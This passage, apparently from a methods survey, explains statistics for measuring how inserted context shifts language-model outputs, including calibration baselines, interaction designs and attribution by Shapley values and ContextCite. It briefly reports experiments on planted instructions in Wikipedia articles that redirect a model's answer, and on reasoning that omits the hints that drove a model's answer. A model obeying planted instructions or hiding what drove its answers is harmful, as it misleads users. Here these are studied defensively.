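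The mean baseline may account for part of the gap between relevant and irrelevant contexts. For any one entity, 594 of the 600 contexts are irrelevant, so they make up 99 per cent of the mean. If they all led to the same answer distribution, none could score more than 0.01 nats (−log 0.99), even if that distribution were far from the one the model gives with no insertion. A single relevant context, with a weight of 1/600 in the mean, could score up to 6.4 nats (log 600). The result shows that relevant statements lead to different answers from the other contexts, but not that irrelevant statements have little effect. The irrelevant statements were also of the same kind as the relevant ones but about other entities, like the related contexts that Niu and colleagues found to raise the probability of correct answers.

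Du and colleagues tested whether the persuasion score measures persuasion by having the 6.9-billion-parameter model answer each query. They compared the scores of contexts whose answer the model adopted with the scores of contexts that left its original answer in place. The adopted contexts had significantly higher scores for 59 per cent of the open queries but only 34 per cent of the closed ones. One possible reason is that the score, a KL divergence, also rises when a context makes the model more confident in its original answer. If the baseline probability of "yes" is 0.6, a context that raises it to 0.95 scores 0.33 nats, while a context that lowers it to 0.4, and so changes the answer to "no", scores only 0.08. Du and colleagues similarly suspect that their contexts made models more confident in "yes", which was the original answer to every closed query.

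They also expected familiar entities to be less susceptible than invented ones. In the same model, the expected difference was significant for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the closed ones. The smallest model showed no such difference. For real entities, susceptibility fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

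### Content-free baselines

An older method averages over a few inputs that are meant to have no content. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3 prompts that contain some labelled examples followed by a new text to label. The examples can push the model toward one label. After one negative and one positive film review, both labelled, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent when the text to label was just "N/A".

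Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability after a content-free input. If the model assigns "Positive" 0.60 and "Negative" 0.40 after a real review, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the predicted label becomes "Negative". The method therefore chooses the label whose log-probability increases most from the content-free control to the real review. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

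The baseline in their experiments was the average over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a hidden word. They chose this combination because it worked best on one set of news articles, then used it for every other task.

No string is free of content in every prompt, though. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model tended to judge that the sentence answered the question, perhaps because the two texts were identical. Sequences of random words also gave a biased baseline. Averaging over more of them would not remove this bias, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one control to the next.

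Zhou and colleagues use real inputs instead. They average each label's score over a batch of texts to be classified, then subtract this average from that label's score for each text. Averaged over 13 tasks, this gave higher accuracy than the other corrections they tested. Like the susceptibility score, the subtraction removes whatever the inputs have in common. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive, part of the average score for "Positive" reflects the reviews themselves, and subtracting it could push some positive reviews into the wrong category.

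### Estimating uncertainty

Probabilities often differ more between items than the insertion changes them within any one item. A paired test therefore uses d, the difference between two conditions for the same item. The paired t-test divides the mean of d by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of items. An item's starting probability can still affect the size of d, but it no longer adds to the noise directly.

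Yang and colleagues apply this test to compare an edit with a paraphrase of the same prompt. For each prompt, d is the divergence caused by the edit minus the divergence caused by a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. For measures defined only over a whole dataset, such as the percentage of changed answers, they use a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement 1,000 times, keep the edited and paraphrased versions of each prompt together, and count how often the difference disappears.

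They used these tests to re-examine a study of 100 medical cases in which researchers had changed the patient's gender or the style of the writing. Of 120 tests, only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language in the smaller of two Llama models. None of the tests for gender was significant. With 100 cases, however, the tests could easily miss a small effect.

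A mixed-effects model handles more complicated designs. Arnett and colleagues fit one to their priming data, in which the outcome y is the target's share of the probability:

y = β₀ + β₁ × (matching prime) + u(item) + error.

The term in brackets is 1 after a matching prime and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the average priming effect. u(item) lets each item have its own starting level. If every item appears once in each condition, the regression gives much the same result as a paired t-test. With ten sentences per item and condition, the researcher should also let the size of the effect vary between items. Otherwise the regression treats the ten sentences as separate pieces of evidence about items in general, and the result looks more certain than it is. Averaging the ten sentences within each item and condition first also avoids this problem.

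A permutation test assumes less about how the data are distributed. Du and colleagues calculate the difference between two groups of contexts, shuffle the group labels 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large. Because they run one test for each relation, they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Arnett and colleagues use the same correction.

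All these methods can fail if items share material. The 56 pairs in Goworek and Dubossarsky's wording test combine only eight words. In one condition without a redefinition, an inserted sentence raised a tracked word's probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.14/√56 = 0.02. If the effect depended entirely on one of the two words, there would be only eight independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.14/√8 = 0.05. The true standard error is probably between the two. In the full set of 870 pairs from 30 words, the two standard errors differ by a factor of more than five.

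Researchers can account for shared words by adding a term for each word to the mixed-effects model, or by resampling words instead of individual pairs. They can also introduce this kind of dependence by accident when they reuse sentences. Arnett and colleagues had fewer sentences in Spanish, Polish and Greek than in Dutch, so they recombined primes and targets until each set had 144 pairs. They write that this gives the same statistical power, but reused sentences add less information than new ones. A term for each item does not by itself account for a prime that appears in several items.

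### When only sampled answers are available

Some models don't reveal their probabilities, and reasoning models reach an answer only after a long text that differs from run to run. In these cases researchers have to estimate the shift from sampled answers. Guo and colleagues sampled 500 answers per prompt from two of their models and 200 from the third. If k of n answers are the hinted option, they estimate its log-odds as

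log [ (k + ½) / (n − k + ½) ].

The added halves keep the estimate finite when k is 0 or n, but they also cap it at 6.9 for 500 samples. If the model already chose an option 490 times, its estimated log-odds are 3.8, so even a very strong hint can raise the estimate by at most 3.1.

Many studies take one answer per condition and count how often it changes, but some answers would change even if the prompt stayed the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this with a language model that makes a series of decisions about simulated patients. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything, then compared all 45 pairs of runs for each case on six decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons, ranging from 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across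 six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also derive how a real effect adds to this rate. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of a "yes" decision in two conditions. Two independent runs of the first condition disagree with probability f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀), and two runs of the second with probability f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁). One run from each condition will disagree with probability

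p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)².

The effect enters the rate of changed answers only as a square, so a shift of 0.10 adds just 0.01. Suppose an insertion raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60. Answers then differ between the two conditions 50 per cent of the time, the same rate as between two runs without the insertion, so a researcher who compared those rates would conclude that the insertion did nothing.

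The direction of the changes shows the effect. In 1,000 such cases, about 300 answers would change from "no" to "yes" and 200 from "yes" to "no". If the insertion had no effect, the two counts should be about equal, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. McNemar's test compares the two counts and needs only one run per condition, but it can miss an insertion that raises the probability of "yes" in some cases and lowers it in others.

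Rerunning an unchanged prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. Adding or rewording text can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the property under study, even in a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the medical cases that Yang and colleagues re-examined, the effect of the edit was larger than sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

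Chance changes also affect studies that select the cases in which an insertion seems to have worked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic inserted hints into questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Some of these switches would have happened by chance, and a model has no reason to mention a hint that did not cause its switch.

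Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the form of the correction:

corrected score = min( share of switches that mention the hint / α, 1 ).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for chance switches. If α is the fraction of switches that the hint caused, dividing by α removes the chance switches from the denominator. For example, if 40 of 100 switches mention the hint and 20 of the 100 happened by chance, α is 0.8 and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

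One way to estimate α is to count switches to options that the hint does not suggest. On a question with four options, a model that starts with an unhinted answer can switch to the hinted option or to either of two others. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to the others. If chance switches are equally likely to go to each option, about 20 of the 100 happened by chance. This estimate is rough because chance switches are likely to favour the model's second choice, and the hint may draw answers away from the other options. Dividing by α also assumes that the model never mentions the hint after a chance switch. If it sometimes does, the corrected score is too high.

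## When the effect of one insertion depends on another

A prompt often contains several inserted texts. Two of them interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For example, an instruction may work well on its own but fail when a later sentence contradicts it. Measuring an interaction takes four versions of the prompt: one with neither text, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

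### A difference of differences

Suppose the query is "The cat chased the tiny gray", where "mouse" is a natural next word. One insertion is an instruction to read the word "letter" as "mouse", and the other is the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs."

| | No sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | A: query | B: sentence, query |
| Instruction | C: instruction, query | D: instruction, sentence, query |

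Let A, B, C and D also stand for the probability of a candidate token after each prompt. The effect of the sentence is B − A without the instruction and D − C with it. The interaction is the difference between these differences:

(D − C) − (B − A) = (D − B) − (C − A).

The right-hand side shows that the same number also measures how much the sentence changes the effect of the instruction. If it is zero, the two effects are additive, meaning that D equals A plus the separate effects of the instruction and the sentence.

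Linguists have used this calculation to test how well models handle grammar. In "The investigators know who the story about the politician is likely to damage severely", no noun follows "damage", because "who" stands in for it. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, tested GPT-2 on 33 sets of such sentences. When the noun was missing, replacing "that" with "who" lowered the surprisal of the next words by 3.50 bits on average (one bit is a factor of two in probability). When the noun was present, as in "damage the campaign severely", the same replacement raised the noun's surprisal by 4.22 bits. The interaction is 4.22 − (−3.50) = 7.72 bits.

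The total interaction doesn't show whether the model has learned that a missing noun requires "who", that "who" requires a missing noun, or both. Nearly all of an interaction can come from one of these two effects, so *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports them separately.

The four prompts must also differ only in the two factors under study. Pistotti and colleagues criticise an earlier test in which the sentences with "that" also filled a second gap, which the sentences with "who" left open. The interaction in that test combines the effects of both changes.

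### The redefinition experiment

Goworek and Dubossarsky used this design to test how a redefinition interacts with a sentence that supports or undermines it. They formed 870 word pairs from ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote ten ordinary sentences for each word. Replacing that word with the other word in a pair made each sentence anomalous. For example, "The mouse eats crumbs" became "The letter eats crumbs" (the real sentences are longer). Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one query per word. Each prompt to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct contained an instruction, a sentence, both or neither, followed by a query.

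The instruction alone raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary completion from 18 to 2 per cent. Without the instruction, putting "The letter eats crumbs" before the query about the cat raised the probability of "mouse" by 5 percentage points and left that of "letter" almost unchanged, so the odd usage was not enough to make the model use "letter" to mean "mouse".

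When the instruction and the sentence appeared together, the result depended on how they were related.

| Relation | Instruction | Sentence | Ordinary completion of the query | Instruction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | "mouse" | Preserved |
| Compatible | Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "letter" | Weakened |
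| Contradicting | Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | "letter" | Reversed |
| Competing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "mouse" | Reversed |

Goworek and Dubossarsky explain these results by the meaning each sentence implies. The reinforcing sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as the instruction does. The contradicting sentence does the same after an instruction to do the opposite. The competing sentence calls the animal a mouse, although the instruction gave that meaning to "letter". The compatible sentence shows that "mouse" still has its usual meaning, which may make the word a weaker candidate for the meaning "letter".

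An experiment that tested other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs shows the size of these effects. Each cell below gives the change the sentence caused, in percentage points, first for the redefined word and then for the query's ordinary completion. The last wording told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them.

| Relation | No instruction | "For the rest of this conversation" | "For the next sentence only" | Interpretation only |
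|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | +1, +4 | +15, 0 | −14, +2 | 0, 0 |
| Compatible | 0, +7 | +5, +2 | −8, +2 | +1, 0 |
| Contradicting | 0, +10 | −36, +50 | −30, +29 | −33, +36 |
| Competing | 0, +10 | −28, +34 | −21, +20 | −17, +12 |

Subtracting the "no instruction" column from any other column gives the interaction. For the ordinary completion in the contradicting case, it is 50 − 10 = 40 points with the first wording, 19 with the second and 26 with the third. In the competing case it is 24, 10 and 2 points, so with the third wording the sentence raised the ordinary completion only slightly more than it did without an instruction. The weakening in the compatible case also varies with the wording, since the redefined word lost probability with one of these wordings and gained a little with the other two.

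Goworek and Dubossarsky calculate sign agreement separately for each condition, so the measure does not give the percentage of pairs that show an interaction. To find that percentage, a researcher would have to calculate the difference of differences for each pair and count the signs.

### Whether the baseline removes repetition

The instruction names both words of the pair, so contextual entrainment could make both more likely. Goworek and Dubossarsky noticed such a rise after queries that the redefinition did not fit. They compare their prompts with matched prompts that lack the instruction, and they write that this comparison controls for the rise "by design".

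The claim is right for the words in the instruction. They appear in both prompts, so their separate contribution cancels in the subtraction, provided that it and the effect of the sentence are additive. But the sentence, which appears in only one prompt, also contains one of the two words. Any boost from that repetition remains in the measured effect.

The repeated word predicts the main result. In both cases where the instruction's effect reversed, the sentence repeated the ordinary completion, and that word became more likely. In the other two cases, the sentence repeated the redefined word, which the instruction had already made likely. A model that favoured whichever of the two words was mentioned last would produce much the same pattern.

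Comparing conditions in which the repeated word plays the same role gives a fairer test of the explanation based on meaning:

- The reinforcing and compatible sentences both repeat the redefined word. The first uses it anomalously and the second in its ordinary sense.
- The contradicting and competing sentences both repeat the ordinary completion, again with an anomalous use in the first and an ordinary use in the second.

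The reinforcing and compatible sentences did not differ consistently across the three wordings. The redefined word was more likely after the reinforcing sentence than after the compatible one with one wording, less likely with another and about equally likely with the third. The contradicting sentence had a larger effect than the competing one on both words with all three wordings. Its effect on the ordinary completion was larger by 16, 9 and 24 points, although the two sentences had equal effects without an instruction. Repetition alone does not explain that difference. The contradicting sentence's implied meaning might, but so might its oddness, since improbable examples tend to influence models more than probable ones.

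Another comparison shows that any effect of repetition depends on the instruction. The reinforcing and competing prompts have the same instruction and query, and their sentences differ only in whether they contain "mouse" or "letter". With no instruction, the "mouse" sentence raised the probability of "mouse" by 10 points and the "letter" sentence raised it by 4, a difference of 6 points. With the instruction "for the rest of this conversation", the difference was 34 points.

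A useful control would be a sentence that mentions "mouse" without indicating what it means, such as "The next word on the list is mouse". If this sentence reversed the instruction's effect as strongly as "The mouse eats crumbs" does, the reversal could be explained without reference to meaning.

Goworek and Dubossarsky concede that their results do not distinguish a change in interpretation from entrainment. They also point out that the instruction is about how to interpret a word, while the query measures which word the model produces. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" could reasonably go on writing "mouse". The study tested one model with a small, hand-picked vocabulary and one query per word. Some substitutions changed the part of speech, and others, such as "hot" for "cold", could leave a plausible sentence.

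### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two insertions interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a sentence adds 2 to a token's log-odds whether or not an instruction is present. If the token's probability starts at 0.01 without the instruction and 0.50 with it, the sentence raises the probability to about 0.07 in the first case and about 0.88 in the second.

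| Measure | Sentence's effect without the instruction | Sentence's effect with the instruction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.06 | +0.38 | +0.32 |
| Log-probability | +1.94 | +0.57 | −1.37 |
| Log-odds | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |

One could conclude from the same four probabilities that the instruction strengthens the sentence's effect, weakens it or makes no difference. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls the first kind of result a mechanical interaction because it comes only from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities.

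Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for experiments on memory. Nobody knows exactly how the amount of information in memory determines the probability of recall. So if recall falls by 30 points in one condition and 20 in another, people did not necessarily forget faster in the first. Depending on how recall relates to information, they could have lost the same amount of information in both conditions, or more in the second.

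Researchers know the function that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, so they can calculate the log-odds, but they still have to decide which scale suits their question. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) illustrates the choice with a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither risk, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people exposed to smoking alone, 10.2 times as high for those exposed to asbestos alone, and 43.1 times as high for those exposed to both. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the increases in risk added, and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The data are consistent with adding (the gap between 43.1 and 30.9 was not significant) and fall far short of multiplying. The additive scale is relevant for a policy-maker who wants to know how many cases stopping smoking would prevent in each group.

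Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot will write a word should look for interactions in probabilities, but there is more reason to use log-odds when asking whether two insertions act on the model independently. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a certain persona answers questions, and also pushed its internal activations toward that persona. In probabilities, the effect of more examples depended strongly on the size of the push. But a formula in which the two effects add in log-odds predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98.

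When the scale is unknown, the cause of an interaction may be impossible to identify. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model scored texts after being told to give more or less weight to two of the texts' qualities at once. The interactions were about a third as large as the separate effects. The paper notes that the instructions might have changed each other's influence on the weights, or the scores might not rise in proportion to the weights.

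### Reversals of sign

No change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. If a sentence raises a token's probability when an instruction is absent and lowers it when the instruction is present, any rescaling that keeps the probabilities in the same order will still show a rise in the first case and a fall in the second. The effects therefore cannot be additive, because additivity requires the two changes to be equal.

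Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such interactions nonremovable. They are uncommon. Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal, only four were nonremovable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) explain in *Buy three but get only two* that a researcher has to check both factors. The interaction is nonremovable if adding the sentence reverses the sign of the instruction's effect, even if the sentence's own effect keeps its sign.

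A "reversal" in the redefinition experiment is a change in which of two words is more probable, which is different from a change in the sign of an effect. In the contradicting and competing cases, the sentence made the ordinary completion more probable both with and without the instruction, so the sign of its effect did not change.

The effect of the instruction may have changed sign, however. Adding the contradicting sentence's effects in the "rest of this conversation" column to the main experiment's starting points gives these rough probabilities for the ordinary completion:

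| | No sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 18% | 28% |
| Instruction | 2% | 52% |

The instruction lowers the probability from 18 to 2 per cent when the sentence is absent but raises it from 28 to 52 per cent when the sentence is present. The sentence therefore raises the probability from 18 to 28 per cent without the instruction and from 2 to 52 per cent with it. The second range contains the first, so the sentence has a larger effect with the instruction on any scale that preserves order. With the other two wordings, the probability with both insertions would be 31 and 38 per cent, still above 28. For the competing sentence, it would be 36, 22 and 14 per cent, so the sign of the instruction's effect changes with only one wording. These figures are approximate because they combine averages from different sets of pairs and different wordings.

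The results for the redefined word are weaker evidence. With the instruction, the contradicting sentence lowered the word's probability by 36 points, from 59 to 23 per cent. Without the instruction there was no change, but the probability was already close to zero. The 36-point fall is a change of about −1.6 in log-odds, which would take a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.02 per cent, a difference that rounds to zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues advise caution with interactions in which one effect seems to be absent only because the measure is near its limit.

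The sentence's own effect changes sign in one of the conditions where the redefinition does not fit the query. Before "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the", the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" raised the probability of "letter" by 7 points on average. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the same sentence lowered that probability by 12 to 29 points across all four alternative wordings.

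The argument about rescaling holds for a single pair of words, but it may not hold for an average, because the sign of an average can depend on the scale, as shown earlier. The percentage of pairs whose effect changes sign would be more convincing than an average.

The other caution is that a token's probability depends on the logits of other tokens, so a sentence's effect on that probability can change sign even when the effects on every logit are additive. In an invented example, "letter" has a logit of 0, "mouse" has −6, and a third token that represents all other words has 0. An instruction adds 6 to the logit of "mouse". A sentence adds 2 to "mouse" and 0.5 to "letter", whether or not the instruction is present. Without the instruction, the sentence raises the probability of "letter" from 0.50 to 0.62, because "mouse" is too improbable to matter. The instruction makes "mouse" as probable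 as "letter", and adding the sentence then lowers "letter" from 0.33 to 0.16 because it raises the logit of "mouse" by more.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities avoids this problem, because it equals the difference between their logits. In the example, the sentence raises the log ratio of "mouse" to "letter" by 1.5 both with and without the instruction, so the interaction is zero.

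### Holding the repeated words fixed

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses this log ratio in another redefinition experiment, which also controls for repeated words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The measure is log P("forest") − log P("hospital"), where "hospital" represents the familiar meaning. The control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". In both prompts "forest" appears once and "hospital" never does, so repetition of the answers cannot explain a difference in the log ratio.

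In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log ratio was 8.0 for "doctor" and averaged 16.6 over six control words, so the familiar meaning of "doctor" roughly halved it. Counting correct answers would not have revealed this difference, because the model strongly preferred "forest" in every case. Across the 11 models that Wang tested, the average reduction ranged from 1.3 to 2.7.

This comparison covers only two of the four prompts in a full design, both with a definition. Wang also asked for a word related to "doctor" with no definition, to measure how strongly each model ordinarily preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each additional unit of that preference predicted a loss only about 0.1 units larger. If the definition and the familiar meaning had additive effects, one might expect much more of the preference to carry over, so the definition seems to suppress most of it. But some of the preference may reflect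 "hospital" being a more likely answer than "forest" to any question, and subtracting the control removes that part. Asking for a word related to "class" with no definition would supply the fourth prompt and measure the interaction directly.

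## Dividing the effect among several pieces of context

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences that both state the answer to the query. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with one or both. Together the sentences raise the probability by 0.8, and there are several ways to divide that increase between them.

Removing either sentence from the full prompt doesn't change the probability, because the other is still there, so this measure gives each a credit of 0. Adding either sentence to a prompt that has neither raises the probability by 0.8, which gives each a credit of 0.8. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each sentence's contribution over the orders in which the sentences could be added. Whichever comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4.

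All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. The effect of removal helps with shortening the prompt, because it shows that deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the probability. The effect of adding a sentence to an empty context shows whether that sentence would be enough by itself. The Shapley value divides the total effect into shares, so its credits add up to 0.8, whereas those for removal add up to 0 and those for insertion to 1.6.

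The Shapley value cannot show whether the sentences duplicate each other. In each of these invented cases it gives both sentences 0.4.

| Relation between the sentences | Neither | One | Both | Credit by removal | Credit by insertion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Needed together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

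Deleting one sentence has no effect in the first case but stops the model from giving the answer in the third. The credit by removal minus the credit by insertion is the interaction defined in the previous section, so reporting both credits shows which case applies.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values in longer contexts

Leave-one-out extends the removal measure to a context with many pieces, which are usually sentences or paragraphs. The researcher keeps the model's original response, removes one piece of context, runs the model again and checks how probable that same response has become. Each such removal and rerun is an ablation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a piece s as

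score(s) = log p(R | C, q) − log p(R | C without s, q),

where C is the whole context, q is the query and R is the response. A context of d pieces takes d + 1 runs, one with everything in place and one for each removal.

The Shapley value is far more expensive. Let v(S) be the measured outcome when the prompt contains only the pieces in the set S. The value of piece i is

φ(i) = (1/d) Σ [ average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S of k other pieces ],

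where the sum runs over k from 0 to d − 1. The formula first averages the effect of adding i to all sets of the same size, then averages over the sizes. An exact calculation needs the outcome for every possible subset of the pieces. For 98 sentences that is about 3 × 10²⁹ runs.

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of the pieces. For each order, they add the pieces to the prompt one at a time, each in its original position, and record how much each one changes the outcome. A piece's average change over many random orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. With 98 sentences, 50 orders would take about 4,850 runs, and halving the sampling error would take four times as many.

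*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. It stores each token of the context with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar and counts each as a vote for or against that token. A known algorithm computes exact Shapley values for such a vote in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens. On two benchmarks for finding the source of particular words in a response, the method improved accuracy by 11 to 23 per cent.

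However, these values are exact only for the vote, and the calculation does not involve rerunning the language model with part of its context missing. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. If the model writes "car", the word "automobile" in a passage therefore cannot receive positive credit, even if that passage was the reason for the answer.

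### How ContextCite works

ContextCite is a compromise between testing one removal at a time and testing every subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences and keep the model's original response.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, delete the rest, and run the model to find the probability of the original response.
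3. Repeat this with new subsets, for example 32 times, and convert each probability into log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

The linear model is

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v is 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The weight w of each sentence is its attribution score. To explain one statement in a longer response, the researcher uses the probability of that statement given the query, the remaining context and the part of the response before it. The same runs can serve every statement in the response.

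An ordinary regression with 98 sentences would need at least 99 runs to determine its 98 weights and the constant. ContextCite works with 32 because it uses LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. If only k of the d sentences matter, the required number of runs grows in proportion to k log d, so a much longer context needs only a few more runs if the number of important sentences stays the same.

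To check that few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was usually small for both news summaries and answers to questions. But this test cannot detect redundant sentences, because removing any one of them barely changes the probability. The model could therefore draw on more sentences than were counted.

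The linear model also assumes that effects add up in log-odds. This was nearly true in an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences mattered and removing both had about the same effect as the two separate removals combined. It is false for the redundant pair at the start of this section. If each of the four subsets is equally common and there is no penalty, the best-fitting linear model gives each sentence a weight of 2.2 and makes these predictions:

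| Sentences present | Actual probability | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The model predicts that deleting one sentence will lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but the deletion has no effect. The scores do show that both sentences matter, which leave-one-out would miss.

With more copies of the same information, the scores shrink quickly. A copy makes a difference only when every other copy is absent, which happens in one of every 2^(m−1) random subsets when there are m copies. In the example, where the total effect is 4.4 in log-odds, each of five copies would have a fitted weight of 0.27 and a Shapley value of 0.88. With ten copies, only one in 1,024 subsets would omit them all, so a researcher who ran 32 subsets would probably never see the answer's probability fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name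 repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest setting aside a few runs to check the linear model's predictions.

A change in the regression can produce Shapley values. In a method called Kernel SHAP, a subset containing k of the d pieces receives the weight

(d − 1) / [ N(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where N(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten pieces, a subset of one counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings, equal weights identified sentences whose removal did more damage to the response, especially when there were few runs. That is a test of finding influential sentences, though, and Kernel SHAP's purpose is to divide the total effect.

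Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. A score for the middle sentence therefore includes the effect of changing the last one's meaning.

### Scoring the methods

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by two scores, both based on further ablations. The top-k log-probability drop measures the damage done by removing the k highest-ranked pieces together:

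drop = log p(R | C, q) − log p(R | C without the top k pieces, q).

A larger drop means that the method found more influential pieces. For k = 1, leave-one-out always gets the largest possible drop, because it tries removing each piece on its own. In the redundant example, removing one sentence gives a drop of 0 and removing both gives log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. A method has to rank both sentences at the top to get the drop of 2.2. Leave-one-out might not, since it scores each of them 0 and would rank an unrelated sentence with a tiny effect above them.

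The linear datamodeling score tests whether attribution scores predict the effect of removing many pieces at once. The researcher draws random subsets of the context, adds up the scores of the pieces in each one, and measures the probability of the original response with only those pieces present. The result is the Spearman correlation between the sums and the probabilities, which is 1 when both rank the subsets in the same order.

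Because this second score uses only ranks, it can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. For the redundant pair, the linear model's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the actual probabilities over the four subsets, although the model incorrectly predicts the effect of deleting one sentence. The random subsets also leave out about half of a long context, so a method could predict the effects of these large deletions well but those of small edits poorly.

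Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one document, TyDi QA has questions about a Wikipedia article, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarise. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of textual similarity. Its linear datamodeling scores were lower when the pieces were single words. Words depend on each other more than sentences do, and a statement may rely on many of them, so both of the method's assumptions are less realistic for words.

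They also used ContextCite to look for planted instructions, such as a sentence in a Wikipedia article telling the model to change its answer. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text received the highest score 90 times. In two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, it scored highest in 90 and 85 per cent of cases. In some of the failures, the attack changed only a detail of the response, such as which form of pool a player was famous for. Most of that response still depended on the genuine article.

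### Choosing the runs adaptively

ContextCite chooses all its subsets at random, and many turn out to be uninformative. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each subset. They keep a probability distribution over the sentences' weights, which records the current estimates and their uncertainty. In each round, they draw one set of weights from this distribution, include every sentence whose drawn weight is positive, run the model and update the distribution. Sentences with uncertain weights are included in some rounds and left out of others, so the method keeps testing them.

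The table shows the drop in log-probability after removing the top three sentences, when each method had 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
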